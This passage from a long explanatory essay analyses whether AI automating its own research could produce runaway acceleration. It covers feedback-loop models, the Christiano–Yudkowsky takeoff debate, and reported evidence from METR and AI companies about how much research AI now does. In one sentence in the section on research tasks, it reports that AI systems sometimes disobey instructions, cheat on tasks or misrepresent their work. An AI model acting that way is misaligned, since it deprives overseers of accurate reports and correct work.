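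Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads growth to a singularity within six years. As in the other models, the singularity is the date at which an equation breaks down. Part of the acceleration comes from more and better chips, so this isn't a software-driven intelligence explosion.

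Hardware loops are slower than the software loop, but they may be more likely to sustain accelerating progress. Forethought puts the chance at about 50% for the software loop by itself, 65% for the loop through chip technology and 80% for the one through chip production. These figures are judgements, but if they are roughly right, a software loop that fades might be followed by a slower acceleration over the years it takes to design chips and build factories.

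### Waiting for training runs

Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more. If each generation needed a new three-month run, there could be no more than four generations a year, however quickly AI researchers worked. This would slow the loop but not necessarily make it fade, because it wouldn't limit the gain from each generation.

A laboratory also has some control over this limit, because it can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, as in the loop that Eth and Davidson describe. With algorithms 16 times as efficient, a run of the usual three months would be equivalent to using 16 times as much compute as before. The laboratory could instead do a run equivalent to four times as much compute and finish in about three weeks.

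Laboratories can also keep improving a trained model without repeating the long first phase of training. They can train it further on particular skills, or give it better tools or better software for planning its work. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible workaround but think it is unclear how much it can achieve.

### Data from the world

Language models learned much of what they know from text on the internet, and the supply of that text is growing slowly. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Examples written by experts may not fill the gap, because people may struggle to demonstrate how to do something better than any person can.

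Problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming, offer a way around this shortage. Much of AI research has the same advantage, since an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. A proposed drug is much harder to check because researchers have to wait for cells, animals or patients to respond, so progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback.

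Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some data improvements, such as filtering the worst text out of a training set, can be made only once. But people can keep making new tasks and simulated environments for models to practise on, and AI might take over that work. In contrast, Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a data shortage should matter less as algorithms improve.

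Slow feedback from the world may do more to limit what the loop improves than to stop the loop, because so much AI research takes place on computers. AI could keep getting better at AI research while improving much more slowly at medicine or management.

### Fast at code, slow at everything else

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability AI needs to find better algorithms from the broad capability that makes it useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow kind has to improve for the software loop to accelerate. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while skills that are harder to check may need data that the loop doesn't produce.

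Broad capability can slow down even while algorithms accelerate. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up further algorithmic progress by 1.2%, which puts the loop above its threshold of 1, but also weakens the effect of algorithms on broad capability by 0.3%. Cunningham and colleagues' formula subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves 0.9. That is below the threshold, so broad capability grows at a falling rate. A company might then report large gains in training efficiency while its customers notice less and less improvement.

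Work on narrow capabilities may also improve broad ones. An AI system trying to raise its benchmark score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use, and either could help it with almost any job. But Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

AI research can be uneven in the same way. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them.

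| Gain in the process that AI improves | Compute for that process | Compute for both | Overall gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 100 | none |
| 2-fold | 25 | 75 | 1.33-fold |
| 4-fold | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.6-fold |
| 16-fold | 3.1 | 53.1 | 1.88-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 0.05 | 50.05 | just under 2-fold |

Suppose training consists of two processes that each need 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that process's efficiency makes training as a whole a third more efficient, but even a thousandfold improvement can't quite double overall efficiency, because the other process still needs its 50 units. If the first gains came quickly enough to speed up the research that produced the next ones, the laboratory's progress would spurt and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues think uneven improvement is likely to cause such spurts. Progress could speed up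 again if AI learned to improve the other process too.

An algorithm can also reach a point where it can't be improved much further. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they already use 50% of a chip's capacity, better kernels can at most double the chip's output. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands and may still improve much more.

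Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results people or programs can check cheaply, such as making an existing model run faster. A new model design is harder to judge because its advantages may appear only after an expensive training run. Rapid early gains from faster code would therefore be poor evidence that AI could sustain progress on everything else.

### Lambert's lossy loop

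Nathan Lambert thinks frictions of this kind will prevent a runaway. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development and expects at least a year of rapid progress. But he argues that a runaway needs a closed loop, in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and nothing is lost between steps. He expects enough losses that, in hindsight, progress will look more linear than exponential.

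His first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful. The best researchers have to make many ideas work together. In post-training, the work that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, Lambert says over 90% of the challenge is in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model has to stay good at everything else. He also remembers the excitement around AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design while he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but he says it never changed his job.

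His second reason is that adding more agents helps less and less. One researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 or 400 every day. The agents also tend to suggest similar solutions because their underlying models are similar. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses the same weakness in the conventional model of the loop. If much of the work has to happen in sequence, a larger workforce can't speed up the work proportionally.

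Lambert's third reason is that people decide who gets the chips. Companies might let agents run local experiments that cost less than a million dollars a day, but he doubts they will give AI billions of dollars' worth of compute to run the whole process. He admits this friction isn't large on its own.

Lambert's argument draws on experience of building models and doesn't estimate how large the losses are, so it can't establish that progress will be linear. It is most convincing about the near future. The need for human supervision limits the number of useful agents, but better AI might supervise them instead. Lambert replies that AI managers will soon run into the same problem of finding enough good ideas. If he is right that agents are weak at judgement and at finding new approaches, those tasks could stop the acceleration. If AI improves at them as well, most of the frictions he describes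 would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

### Chips, money and permission

A company short of compute can buy more chips, and better AI can help pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the software loop by summing the strengths of the channels. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, as in their rough calculation with a fourfold uplift, the economic channels would have to contribute more than 0.44 for the whole system to accelerate. They think such loops already operate within AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year. But investors have funded most of these companies' spending, so the spending depends on investor confidence as well as revenue from the models.

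This wider loop needs factories, electricity and land, and it can face opposition that wouldn't affect software. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local pushback. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years. These numbers don't show how much of the capacity companies built elsewhere. The wider economy also limits the loop, because spending on AI can't keep growing faster than output forever.

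If a new data centre were cancelled, a company could still use AI to do AI research on the chips it already owns. Governments could restrict that research too, and Cunningham and colleagues think political and social barriers could stop an acceleration that was technically possible. But if software progress depends on larger experiments and training runs, local opposition to data centres could slow it without any law on AI research. A delay in selling new models could also slow progress if it left companies with less money for chips.

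## What would AI have to be able to do first?

AI is taking over AI research one kind of task at a time, so a runaway loop would almost certainly follow a period in which AI did only part of the work. This supports the popular claim that many smaller steps must come first, but we can't infer from it how long those steps would take or whether the last one would bring a sudden jump.

### Why a weaker version should come first

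*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, makes the best-known case that AI would get better at improving AI gradually. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. AI that is very good at improving AI should therefore come after AI that is fairly good at it. Companies would use the weaker AI because even modest help with research is worth a lot to them, so progress would speed up before the stronger AI existed.

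*Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how AI could speed up AI research more and more as it improves. Coding assistants speed it up a little. AI that can predict good settings for a new model speeds it up more, and AI that works almost as well as a person could do the vast majority of the research. A forecast of progress that ignored this help would be slightly too low for the early stages and much too low for the late ones.

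Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", which is misleading because the growth he predicted is fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly the rate that Nordhaus would call a singularity. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

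Christiano's argument is about whether progress is continuous, not whether it is fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that discontinuous progress requires a switch to a new kind of growth, visible as a sudden step in AI's abilities or in how quickly they improve. Progress can be fast without such a switch if it follows a single curve that gets steep enough, such as a hyperbola. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagined AI that made the whole field of AI research twice as fast. The next doubling of research speed might take six months, and the one after that three, which is hyperbolic growth. A runaway can therefore be continuous. If Christiano is right, though, AI would have doubled the speed of research before the steepest part of the curve.

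### A chain reaction has a threshold

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the opposing view with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. The team increased *k* by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. At first, the number of neutrons rose after each pull and then levelled off. After a final twelve-inch pull, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

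The change follows from the same arithmetic as Davidson's speed-up calculator. If stray neutrons enter a pile at a steady rate, the chain reaction multiplies their number by 10 if *k* is 0.9, by 100 if *k* is 0.99 and by 1,000 if *k* is 0.999. If *k* is above 1, their number grows without limit. Similarly, small improvements in AI's ability to do research might make little difference for years, until one more makes a loop that had been fading out run away instead.

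Yudkowsky didn't claim that AI must behave like uranium. He used the pile to introduce three possible returns on reinvesting intelligence:

- If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. This could happen if each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. The economy has behaved this way for decades, with many people making discoveries and reinvesting the proceeds.
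- If *k* is far above 1 and the gains come back quickly, the first system to cross the threshold leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky supported the last possibility by pointing to human evolution, which produced substantial gains in intelligence without needing exponentially more selection. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI system could use its gains to improve its algorithms and add hardware.

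The Chicago pile also shows that crossing a threshold doesn't have to be sudden. Its *k* was only 1.0006, and about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without those late neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

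Waiting for training runs has a similar effect in AI research. The crossing would be abrupt only if the gains were large as well as self-sustaining, or if AI found improvements that don't need long training runs.

### Chimpanzees, humans and research communities

Another version of the threshold argument is about ability. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar genes but enormously different technology. In *Self-improving AI*, the AI researcher John Storrs Hall (2007) calculated that human births could replace the world's roughly 100,000 chimpanzees in about eight hours, and concluded that our ancestors had crossed "some mental watershed". If a small change in design produced such a difference, a small change to an AI system might do the same.

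Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful. If general intelligence is valuable, he argued, they will look for it early and sell weak versions of it. Yudkowsky answered that the human case is still evidence about how minds work, whatever evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved to chip stone tools and outwit rivals could also design nuclear plants, without separate changes for each new skill.

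Both replies are partly convincing. Commercial pressure makes it less likely that a valuable ability will go unnoticed until it is very strong, but companies can't sell a weak version of an ability that doesn't yet exist. We can't infer from the human example alone how often small changes in design have such large effects.

Hall accepted a threshold but put it higher than one human-level machine. He asked whether any system could improve itself without limit, because learning programs had always stopped improving at some point. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, for example, seemed to work well at first and then stalled. Individual people also have limited memories and can become rigid in their thinking. Science as a whole has no obvious limit, because researchers start from different assumptions and somebody's eventually fit the facts. Hall therefore argued that unlimited self-improvement requires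 a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist, and that this would make any takeoff slower than people imagined.

Some of his reasons are out of date. He estimated that only about ten supercomputers in the world could run a human-level AI, and he expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But programming has been one of the first skilled jobs AI has changed. A company with one AI researcher could also run many copies of it, so it wouldn't need decades to recruit a community.

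The remaining requirement is variety. If a million copies of one system all have the same blind spots, they may work less like a scientific community than like one person with a great deal of time. Companies might provide variety by training AI researchers differently from one another or by keeping some people involved.

### What would count as evidence?

The existence of AI that is somewhat useful for research doesn't settle the dispute, because both views are compatible with weaker systems coming first. Yudkowsky pointed out that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first critical one. To distinguish the views, we would also need to know how much AI contributes to research and how quickly that contribution is growing.

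Christiano expects the boost AI gives to research to grow in fairly regular steps, and AI to earn a lot of money along the way. In 2022 he said that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, he expected similar systems to be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and more likely about a trillion. If AI doubled the pace of AI research while remaining of little use elsewhere, that would be evidence against his view.

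A small design change that suddenly made AI better at many unrelated tasks would support the threshold view, particularly in an area where companies had already spent heavily, because a jump can also come from new investment. Yudkowsky regards the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a break in the trend, but Christiano expects that progress in Go would look fairly regular after adjusting for how much more DeepMind spent on AlphaGo than earlier teams spent on their programs.

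Economic growth is a poor early test for a runaway. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before a runaway is complete, while Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep growth near its trend until very late. Today's ordinary growth rates fit both views. Measurements inside AI companies would be more useful, such as how much each new model speeds up research and whether that gain is growing steadily. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that existing evidence, including benchmarks, isn't enough to forecast automated AI research, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand.

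### A ladder of abilities

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares AI's growing responsibilities to an employee's. A new engineer may have to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one may have to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, which means choosing the method as well as carrying it out. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter.

AI developers and forecasters have named several stages along this path. OpenAI uses the term "automated research intern" for a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher", which it has described as a system that could carry out larger projects by itself. Anthropic rates how automated its research work is, and at the fourth level its AI model, Claude, leads the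 work under human supervision.

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses milestones based on replacing people. Its "automated coder" could replace a company's entire coding staff. Its "superhuman AI researcher" could replace the researchers too, and its "superintelligent AI researcher" would be far better than the best of them. The table puts these milestones next to the abilities they resemble most.

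| What AI can do | What this requires | What people still do | Closest milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with code | Writing short pieces that usually work | Combine, run and test the pieces | Anthropic's "chatbots" stage |
| Finish tasks of hours | Running code, noticing errors and recovering from them | Set each task and review the result | Anthropic's "coding agents" and "autonomous agents" stages |
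| Do research tasks of days under direction | Turning a goal into a plan, running experiments and interpreting them | Choose the questions and define success | OpenAI's research intern |
| Choose problems and judge results | Telling good ideas from dead ends before spending much compute on them | Set overall aims and divide up the chips | OpenAI's automated researcher, in part |
| Run the whole pipeline | Coordinating data, training and testing for months | Supervise and approve major decisions | Superhuman AI researcher |
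| Design a successor unaided | Deciding what the next model should be and solving problems that nobody foresaw | Nothing that progress depends on | Anthropic's "closing the loop" |

These matches are approximate because the milestones measure different things. An automated coder would have to be reliable at every coding task in a company, including long ones, but it wouldn't need to know which research is worth doing. An AI system that could finish a week's work might not help a laboratory much if people needed a week to check the result. Anthropic has already found that human code review becomes a bottleneck when AI writes more code. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* avoids this problem because it defines each level by how much AI speeds up research labour after people have had perhaps six months to learn to use it.

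Doing research under direction is easily confused with choosing problems. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a way to measure progress. Their result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size companies sell. A researcher who chooses problems has to anticipate such failures before spending months on an idea.

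No row of the table marks the start of a runaway, because progress could accelerate while people still do some of the work, or slow down after AI has taken over all of it.

Anthropic argues that AI could bring compounding acceleration even if it never learned to choose problems well. Most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and major new ideas arrive years apart. If AI did the routine work, people could concentrate on setting the direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the total. This is plausible, but the time people need to set the direction would limit the acceleration, so it wouldn't run away. If that took 5% of the original working time and people got no faster at it, research could become at most 20 times as fast.

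### Picking the apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model (2026) compares possible improvements to apples on a tree, with the easy ones near the ground. An AI system with partial ability can reach only the lower branches. It may strip them very quickly and then achieve little until its reach grows. METR's experiment with NanoGPT, in which agents found easy improvements and then levelled off, fits this model.

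Whether AI can keep improving itself depends partly on how much each improvement helps it make more. Imagine the possible improvements as 100 apples on a tree, of which AI can at first reach only the lowest 40. If each apple it picks brings another half an apple within reach, those 40 let it pick 20 more, then 10, then 5, and so on until it stops at 80. People have to pick the rest. If AI could reach 60 apples at first, the same feedback would let it clear the tree in three rounds. If it started with 60 but each apple brought only 0.3 of another within reach, it would stop at about 86.

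The first burst looks the same in the last two cases, so it shows how far AI could reach at the start but not how much its discoveries extend that reach. If each apple brought at least one more within reach, AI would clear the tree wherever it started, which corresponds to crossing Yudkowsky's threshold. A method that opened up a new kind of research would be like finding another tree with more low apples.

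### Does "many steps" mean "far off"?

The number of steps doesn't determine how long they will take, because a laboratory can work on several at once and one general improvement may help with all of them. Six steps of two years each would take 12 years if done one after another, but seven years if each started when the previous one was half finished.

Finished steps can also speed up the remaining ones. In the table, each completed step makes research 1.5 times as fast. In the last column, each step also takes twice as much work as the one before, which slows progress.

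| Step | No speedup | Each step speeds up research | Same speedup, but each step takes twice as much work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 2 years | 0.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 4 | 2 years | 0.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 0.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 2 years | 0.3 years | 8.4 years |
| Total | 12 years | 5.5 years | 27.7 years |

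In the middle column, the last three steps together take little more than a year, so someone who saw three steps completed in four years and expected the rest to take as long would badly overestimate the time left. In the last column, they would underestimate it. To choose between these columns, we need to know how quickly the work gets harder and how much AI's help grows, and we can't learn either by counting steps.

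Sceptics sometimes reach a low probability by multiplying the chances of many steps. Suppose each of six steps has a 70% chance of happening within ten years. If the steps were independent, the chance of all six would be 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%.

But the steps probably share causes. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, assumes that with enough compute, even the methods of 2020 could have trained AI to do nearly all cognitive tasks. If this is roughly right, more compute and better algorithms would bring all six steps closer. But a basic flaw in current methods might cause several steps to fail.

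Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that current methods are good enough. If they are, each step has a 95% chance of success, and if they aren't, each has a 20% chance. Each step on its own still has a 70% chance, because two thirds of 95% plus one third of 20% is 70%. But the chance of all six succeeding is about 49%, about four times what it would be if the steps were independent. If the first step succeeds, the chance of the second rises from 70% to about 88%, because the success makes it more likely that the methods are good enough.

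Leaving out a necessary step causes the opposite error. In the same example, the first five steps together have a chance of about 52%. If the sixth step is choosing research problems, and it needs a new kind of training with only a 30% chance of working even if the other five steps succeed, the chance of all six is about 15%. A forecaster who looked only at coding and experiments would give an estimate more than three times too high.

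A step left to people can also slow the whole process without stopping it. The economists Jones and Tonetti modelled automation across the economy, based on its history, and found that the tasks left to people make growth accelerate remarkably slowly. An AI laboratory could shift work away from people faster than a whole economy can. But if its staff still had to approve every experiment, they could delay the loop long after AI could do everything else.

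## How far has the automation of AI research got?

By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code and running many of the experiments at the companies that build them, while people still chose what to work on and which results to trust. Progress also seems to have sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's pace at roughly twice its earlier rate and attributed most of the speedup to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

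### The share of the work that AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value.

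Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would probably never have spent that long on them, so the fixes were useful but didn't save it four years of labour.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, an index of how far it has automated its research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 specific types of task at the lowest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model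 then rated each type from 0, for no AI, to 5, for AI working alone.

By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means level 4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the work entirely alone.

The obvious weakness is that Claude rated itself. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how sudden the change was, because the index measures how much work has reached level 4. If dozens of task types are just below that level, a slightly better model can raise them all to level 4 within months.

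In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its "automated research intern", the system that does a few days' research under human direction. Other company statements are vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google as saying much the same about its coding, technical design and research ideas. These statements show how widely the companies use AI, but not how much it contributes.

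### What AI achieves on research tasks

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

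This doesn't mean that AI could make a real training run 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and companies have already tuned the code they use for large runs. The comparison between models is more informative. It shows very rapid improvement at a task with a fixed goal, where the agent can immediately measure whether a change has helped.

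Agents have also done well on a less clearly defined problem. In Anthropic's study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, the goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to larger models.

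A model's judgment about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic looked through sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful detour. It then showed Claude models the work up to each detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's idea was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, had the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026.

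These moments favour the models, because Anthropic chose ones where the researchers had made mistakes. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first result is good evidence that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but not that they have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

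AI systems tend to fail more often on longer and messier work. GPT-6 can't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which take experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so someone has to check their work. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

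In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on two cases. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. But the results fit other evidence that AI can build and run experiments more reliably than it can produce findings that experts accept. An earlier automated system did write a paper that passed peer review, but at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference.

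In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's time-horizon tests can't show whether progress on long tasks has continued, because the best models are now too capable for the tests to measure reliably. Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, about the most that METR can measure with its present tasks, and METR said that its June 2026 figures, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust.

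### Do researchers get more done?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had cut it by 20%, but the programmers took 19% longer with AI. The tools have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence of how useful they are today. It is still a strong reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

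Most of the later numbers are estimates of that kind. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they had the results of such trials in mind.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In March 2026, 130 research staff compared working with Mythos Preview to working without AI. Their median answer was a fourfold uplift, which is the figure Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff using the company's best internal model put their uplift at about 12-fold, roughly double what they reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed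 up its own development?*.

The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded them as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The rise from one poll to the next may be more informative than the numbers themselves, but only if respondents' biases stayed about the same.

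METR's Kwa (2026) used the eightfold rise in merged code instead. He argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. In one common formula, if coding accounts for a third of what makes research productive, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. If coding accounts for more, the gain is larger.

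The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the same formula gives 1.6 instead of 2. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

### Has the pace of progress doubled?

None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving. METR tried to measure that at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It examined training data, compute use, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is a nonprofit that takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models.

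The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models' scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

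The estimate depends on which models are in the data. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it adds newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. When METR included other companies' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The figure for Anthropic's models alone may be higher partly because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because it tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests.

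Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, but in a different way. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in a year. If 5 of those points came from the larger run, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. With so few models to plot, it is hard to tell a one-off jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

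The newest internal models' scores kept rising quickly after Mythos, which makes a single step less likely. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of the loop requires two kinds of progress, also checked METR's result against public data. He expected to cast doubt on it, but the data convinced him. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence Anthropic had redacted, and that the scores were only the part left visible. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. METR may well be right, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

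METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but that growth didn't accelerate along with the scores. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2, so the pace without that extra help would be about 1.2. Anthropic's engineers were already using coding agents in the last months of the earlier period, so this isn't strictly a comparison of research with AI and research without it.

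The case for 80% is harder to judge than the case for the speed-up itself. The timing fits, because progress quickened around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It also thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it lasted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. A new type of model can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research behind it.

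The index could overstate or understate the speed-up in AI progress. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and work without clear answers may not have improved as quickly. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But scores on mathematics tests have barely accelerated even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems, so the tests may not capture some of the improvement.

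Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

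### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had set a twofold speed-up as a warning line in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for which safety measures to take as its models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to reach the line. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for one year to bring as much progress as two years would have brought before.

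The doubling refers to how fast the models improve, not how productive the staff are. Anthropic has to compare its pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that the figure was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already passed the factor-of-2 threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. In September, the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 still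 found no sustained doubling due to AI, although thezvi recalls that it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

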